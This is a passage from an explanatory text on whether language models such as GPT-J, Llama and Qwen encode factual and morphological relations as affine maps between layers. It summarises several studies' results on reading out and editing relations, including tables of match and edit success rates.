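*W* contains the derivatives of *o* with respect to *s*, which measure how much each entry of the output vector changes when an entry of the subject vector changes slightly. Hernandez and colleagues averaged *W* and *b* over eight examples of a relation. They multiplied *W* by β, a number greater than 1, because the derivatives tend to underestimate the change. An operation of this form is an affine map, and it is a translation when βW leaves every vector unchanged.

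They built a set of 47 relations with more than 10,000 facts and worked mainly with GPT-J. For each relation they kept only the examples that the model answered correctly, which left 4,652 of the 9,696 factual ones. For 48% of the relations, the affine map reproduced the model's answer for most new subjects. It failed for others, such as companies and their chief executives, although the model had answered those questions correctly. The model must therefore retrieve some facts by a process that one affine map cannot reproduce.

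A pure translation, which adds the average of *o* − *s* to *s*, did worse than the affine map in every category of relation. This result is only weak evidence about whether offsets are parallel in the unembedding table, because *s* and *o* come from different layers. The model may store the same information along different directions in those layers, and a translation cannot correct for that.

Hernandez and colleagues also used an approximate inverse of *W* to edit subject vectors. To change "trumpet" to "guitar" for Miles Davis, they subtracted his output vector from the one for Cat Stevens, applied the inverse to the difference, and added the result to the subject vector for Miles Davis. Such edits could change the model's answer, but computing the vector to add required a general linear map.

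Xia and Kalita applied the method to BATS in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025). They compared the full affine map with its linear part alone, W s, in GPT-J.

| Relations | Matrix alone | Affine map |
|---|---|---|
| 14 morphological relations | 90% | 95% |
| Other BATS relations | 40% | 61% |

The scores are the share of cases in which the approximation and the model predicted the same top token. Adding an offset alone could not reproduce the morphological relations but did better on semantic and encyclopedic ones. The pattern was the reverse in static vectors, where inflections had the most consistent offsets. The change of layer can explain the difference. To produce "dogs" from an intermediate vector for "dog", the map has to preserve the noun's identity while moving to the last layer's directions, and every noun has a different answer. Many objects share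 the same few colours, so a constant offset that favours common colour words can get many of them right. In Llama-7b, an additive approximation alone matched 45% of the answers about colours across several languages, and the matrix alone matched 19%.

The 90% also includes some easy cases, because the comparison covers only one token. For nouns ending in "-ness", the matrix's top prediction was the full noun for 7 words and only the stem for 35. A stem can count as a match if the model writes the noun as a stem followed by a suffix. The plural results were more convincing, because the top prediction was the full form for all 42 words. Xia and Kalita did not test whether editing with these maps changes the output, so their results only concern what can be read out of the model.

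Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, used affine maps from children to parents in a hierarchy, such as Osaka to Japan, to find a direction for each parent. They first checked whether these directions identified the parents of new entities. Then, to change an entity's parent, for example to move Paris from France to Germany, they subtracted the old parent's direction and added the new parent's. They checked whether the model then gave the new parent a higher probability than the old one.

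| Domain | Llama 3.1 8B, read | Llama 3.1 8B, edited | Qwen3 14B, read | Qwen3 14B, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 70% | 65% | 76% | 55% |
| Research topics | 53% | 12% | 58% | 12% |
| Persons | 88% | 64% | 85% | 25% |
| Organisations | 96% | 52% | 90% | 46% |
| Organisms | 75% | 53% | 80% | 12% |

For organisms, the directions identified the right parent slightly more often in Qwen3 14B than in Llama 3.1 8B, but edits succeeded less than a quarter as often. Directions that identify the parent well can therefore give little control over the output. Qwen3 14B may still use the information, because the edit added the same direction at every layer and a different edit might have worked.

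### Which relations become linear

The failure with companies and chief executives may be related to how often such pairs appear in the training data. Merullo also worked on *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), which found that affine maps tend to fit a factual relation better when its subjects and objects occur together more often in the training data. The correlation is high at every stage of training. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, the maps fit relations with frequent pairs, such as countries and capitals, in GPT-J and OLMo 7B, but not relations with rare pairs, such as companies and chief executives.

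This differs from the finding for word2vec, whose analogies still held after the removal of every sentence that contained both words of a pair. However, the word2vec study measured a translation between word vectors, while the language model study measured an affine map between layers. The frequency result is also a correlation. Countries that appear often with their capitals also appear often in other contexts, so a model has more evidence of every kind about them. Linearity also rises with the model's accuracy on a relation when the prompt contains examples, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the pairs appearing together. Lee and colleagues regard the cause as an open question. One could settle it by repeating the word2vec experiment on a language model, training it once on the full text and once without the sentences that name both a country and its capital.
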